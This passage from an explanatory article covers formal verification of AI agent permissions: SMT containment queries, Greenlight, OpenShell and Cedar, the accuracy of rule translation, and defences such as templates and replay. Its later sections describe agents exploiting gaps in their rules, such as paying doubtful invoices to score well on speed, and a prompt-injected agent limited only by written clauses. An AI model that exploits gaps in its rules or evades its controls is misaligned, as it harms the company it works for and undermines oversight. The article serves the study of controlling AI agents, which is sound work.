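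One of Bice's own examples shows how much work it takes to turn a wish into a rule. Bice compared Greenlight's rules to those of chess, where a piece cannot move in a forbidden way, and offered "never leave a passenger stranded" as a rule for an airline's agent. The rules of chess define every legal move, but no field in a booking request is labelled "stranded", so the airline has to define it. The airline might decide that the agent may cancel a seat only after confirming a replacement. It would then have to decide whether a replacement counts if it is three days later, lands after the last train, or leaves a child travelling alone in an airport overnight. The airline has to think of these questions itself, though a solver can work with any definite answers it gives.

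Dickson's summary of AWS's page on limitations also covers more mundane gaps. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on paying "Aurora Ltd" might miss "AURORA LTD". Greenlight has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies it. The permissions check covers only the gateway the team names, and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another. The page also lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, including how numbers round, and states that some checks end without an answer. Dickson praises this openness and advises companies to check for themselves every condition attached to a "verified, provided that" result.

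People also have to agree on the rules before anyone can translate them. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, points out in the same article that security, legal, communications and finance teams will all want a say. Finance can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. Garman seems to expect this to be a lot of work. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Garman telling consulting firms that AWS's customers "need your help" to put such tools to use.

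### What a solver can prove about a whole policy

No program can prove that a policy is adequate, but programs can answer other useful questions about all the calls it allows. The most common is whether a new policy allows anything the old one forbade, which is called a containment query.

Amazon has asked such questions about its customers' cloud permissions for years. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) describe its tool, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova turns a policy into a formula that is true of a request if some "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does. It passes questions about the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and has built-in methods for arithmetic and text. By 2022 AWS was answering about a billion solver queries a day, according to the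 title of Rungta's paper *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*.

NVIDIA's OpenShell applies the method to agents. It runs each agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read through an interface but not write through it. An agent that works for days may need new permissions, and people can't carefully review every change. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents a policy prover that encodes these permissions as logic and uses the Z3 solver.

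Suppose Dana's agent may read invoices from a file server, and someone edits the permission slightly:

| Policy | Host | Method | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | `files.example` | GET (read) | starts with `/invoices/` |
| New | `files.example` | GET (read) | starts with `/invoices` |

The solver looks for a request x that satisfies

New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x)

To fail the old policy, x must have a different host, a different method or a path that doesn't start with `/invoices/`. The new policy requires the same host and method, so x can fail the old one only because of its path. The solver therefore looks for a path that starts with `/invoices` but not `/invoices/`. It might return `/invoices-old/salaries.csv`, a file that the agent could not read before. A person comparing the two versions could easily overlook the missing slash.

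If the edit had narrowed the path to `/invoices/2026/`, no such request would exist, because any path that starts that way also starts with `/invoices/`. The solver would report that the formula has no solution, which amounts to a proof about every possible request, including infinitely many that no test would cover.

A counterexample doesn't always indicate a mistake. Suppose the bank starts giving binding quotes, and Dana's company replaces the assumed 20 EUR fee in its spending rule with the quoted fee f, which lies between 0 and 20 EUR. With c for current commitments and a for the payment, the rules are:

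- Old: c + a + 20 ≤ 2,000
- New: c + a + f ≤ 2,000

When asked whether the new rule allows any payment that the old one refused, the solver can return c = 1,300, a = 690 and f = 5. The total is 1,995 EUR under the new rule, but was 2,010 EUR under the old one, which refused the payment. This is the payment that the company changed the rule to permit. The solver finds no payment that only the old rule allowed, because c + a would have to be at most 1,980 EUR and c + a + f more than 2,000 EUR, which requires a fee above 20 EUR. So the new rule allows everything the old one did and a little more, and Dana has to decide whether the additional payments should be allowed.

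The query can also check a policy against a property it should always have. AWS uses automated reasoning this way to check whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Dana's company could ask whether any combination of permissions lets the agent both change a supplier's account and pay it.

How easily a solver can answer depends on the policy language. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason for OpenShell's move to Cedar in November. Comparison is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows more than another. Raman also hopes to add rules about earlier events, but AWS's analysis tools for Cedar don't cover such rules, so adding them may make decidable comparison harder to keep.

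None of these queries would have caught the forged invoice. The old and new spending rules both allow it, so it never appears as a difference between them. A query about a property could reveal it, but only after somebody had written the property that goods must arrive. (Agenra's revision test asks the reverse question, whether legitimate sequences of calls survive an edit, and has the same limitation.)

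### How accurately can models translate rules?

AWS argues that logic can replace much of the checking that people do by hand. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise in *Prove It, Part 2* "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA" when software translates business policies into formal logic. That coverage extends only to the rules, whereas a person checking payments by hand might also notice a problem the rules don't cover, such as a bill for goods that nobody remembers ordering.

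The best published figure for translation comes from another AWS team. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to translate a written policy into logic, with optional human guidance. The system then translates individual statements so that a solver can test them against the policy. Where correctness matters most, it translates a statement several times and checks whether the versions mean the same thing. Its soundness exceeded 99% on the team's benchmarks, so it very rarely judged a statement valid when it wasn't.

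That is impressive, but it measures statements tested against a policy, not the share of a company's rules that a model would translate as the company intended. It also doesn't count rules that a document leaves out. Even a similar rate for whole rules would leave many errors in a large rulebook. LoanLogics, one of Greenlight's early users, wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that mortgage lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks. If a model mistranslated one rule in a hundred, a lender with 3,000 rules would have 30 wrong ones, and the agents would consistently follow all 30.

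Comparing several translations seems the most promising part of the method, because disagreements show where the English is ambiguous. If one version of Dana's sentence is D ∨ (K ∧ O) and another is (D ∨ K) ∧ O, a containment query in each direction finds the case where they differ. The system can then ask Dana, "You approved a payment of 800 EUR, and there is no purchase order. Should it go through?" Dana can answer that without reading logic. However, copies of the same model may misread a sentence in the same way, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the translation is correct.

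Trying to formalize a policy can be useful even before anyone proves anything about it, because it forces people and models to make their assumptions explicit. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. A finance team might similarly discover that it had never decided whether a cancelled order still counts as a commitment.

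### What an agent does with the gaps

A gap in the rules matters more if the agent has a reason to exploit it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) makes this argument using the economics of contracts. Real contracts are always incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down every case costs too much, and a court can't verify some of the things the parties care about. The paper argues that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

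They use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human employee whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, because law, custom and the employer's likely reaction fill the gap in the contract. A robot that optimizes only the stated reward has no such guidance.

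Dana's agent could do something similar without breaking a rule. Suppose the company judges it by how quickly it closes invoices. Paying a doubtful invoice closes it today, while querying it might take a week, so the agent learns to pay. A careless clerk might miss one forged invoice, but this agent would tend to pay every doubtful invoice that the rules allow, with a valid proof each time. Economists have long known that people likewise neglect the parts of a job that don't count toward their bonus.

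Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) formalized the argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They consider a person who values several things that draw on shared resources, and an agent whose objective includes only some of those things. Under certain conditions, the agent improves the things in its objective by taking resources from the rest, and with enough optimization, the person ends up far worse off. Their result concerns objectives, whereas a policy sets limits. Limits can stop some of the damage, but the agent can still sacrifice anything that neither the objective nor the policy covers.

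The robot is a less convincing stand-in for AI agents now than it was in 2019. A language model's training data includes a lot about how people treat vases and suspicious invoices, so it may well ask Dana about a strange bill even if no rule requires it. That judgement is useful, but designs in which a gate checks proofs deliberately keep the model outside the trusted base, so their guarantees can't rely on it. If a prompt injection succeeds, only the written clauses still limit what the agent can do.

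### Ways to narrow the gap

Reviewed templates are the best defence against mistranslation. A specialist could write both the sentence "Total payments to suppliers on [list] may not exceed [amount], including a fee of up to [amount] per payment" and its formula, then check once that they match. Dana would fill in the blanks. Templates can also remind people of things they might forget, for example with a required field for evidence of delivery. They work less well for unusual business. A company that pays deposits on custom machinery may find no template that fits and force its rules into the nearest one.

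Adversarial examples help more with omissions. A reviewer looks for a payment that the policy allows but the company would not want made, rather than checking the formula against the document. The solver can suggest candidates near the edges of the rules, such as several payments just under a limit. It can't produce the forged invoice if the model doesn't represent whether goods arrived, so the review also needs someone who knows how supplier fraud works. An agent could also play the attacker, and probably should, since a hijacked agent could later exploit the same gaps.

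Replaying past calls, as Greenlight does before a team accepts a rule, is good at exposing rules that are too strict. If a new delivery rule would have blocked forty legitimate deposits last year, Dana will see them before the factory stops. Dickson recommends running new rules for a while in a mode that only logs what they would block, which does the same for current calls. Replay is much worse at exposing rules that are too loose. Old logs may contain few attacks, and a successful fraud appears in them as an ordinary payment. A language model that drafts rules from those logs could even learn to permit the fraud.

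Narrow permissions limit a loss even if nobody foresaw its cause. Under Dana's cap, a forged invoice can cost the company at most what remains of the 2,000 EUR, even though the cap doesn't detect forgery. If the agent could pay only against purchase orders that a person had signed, a forger would also need a signed order, but the agent would do less and people would have to sign the orders. Greenlight's analysis doesn't yet support several agents working together, though AWS plans to add this, so a team can't assume that two agents with safe permissions are safe as a pair.

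That leaves the cases that the gate refers to a person. Until the rules have earned trust, Dickson would keep someone involved in every irreversible action, and would also give each rule a named owner. This works better than having people approve every action, because, as Bellamkonda notes, they eventually start to miss things. It is less clear what the gate should treat as an exception. Bellamkonda would ask AWS what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Denying access by default blocks a tool that the team never approved, but a broad permission to pay approved suppliers already allows many payments that nobody thought about.

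The forged invoice comes from a familiar supplier and is for an ordinary amount, and no rule would send it to Dana as an exception. To catch it, someone has to check a sample of payments that weren't flagged and ask the warehouse what arrived.
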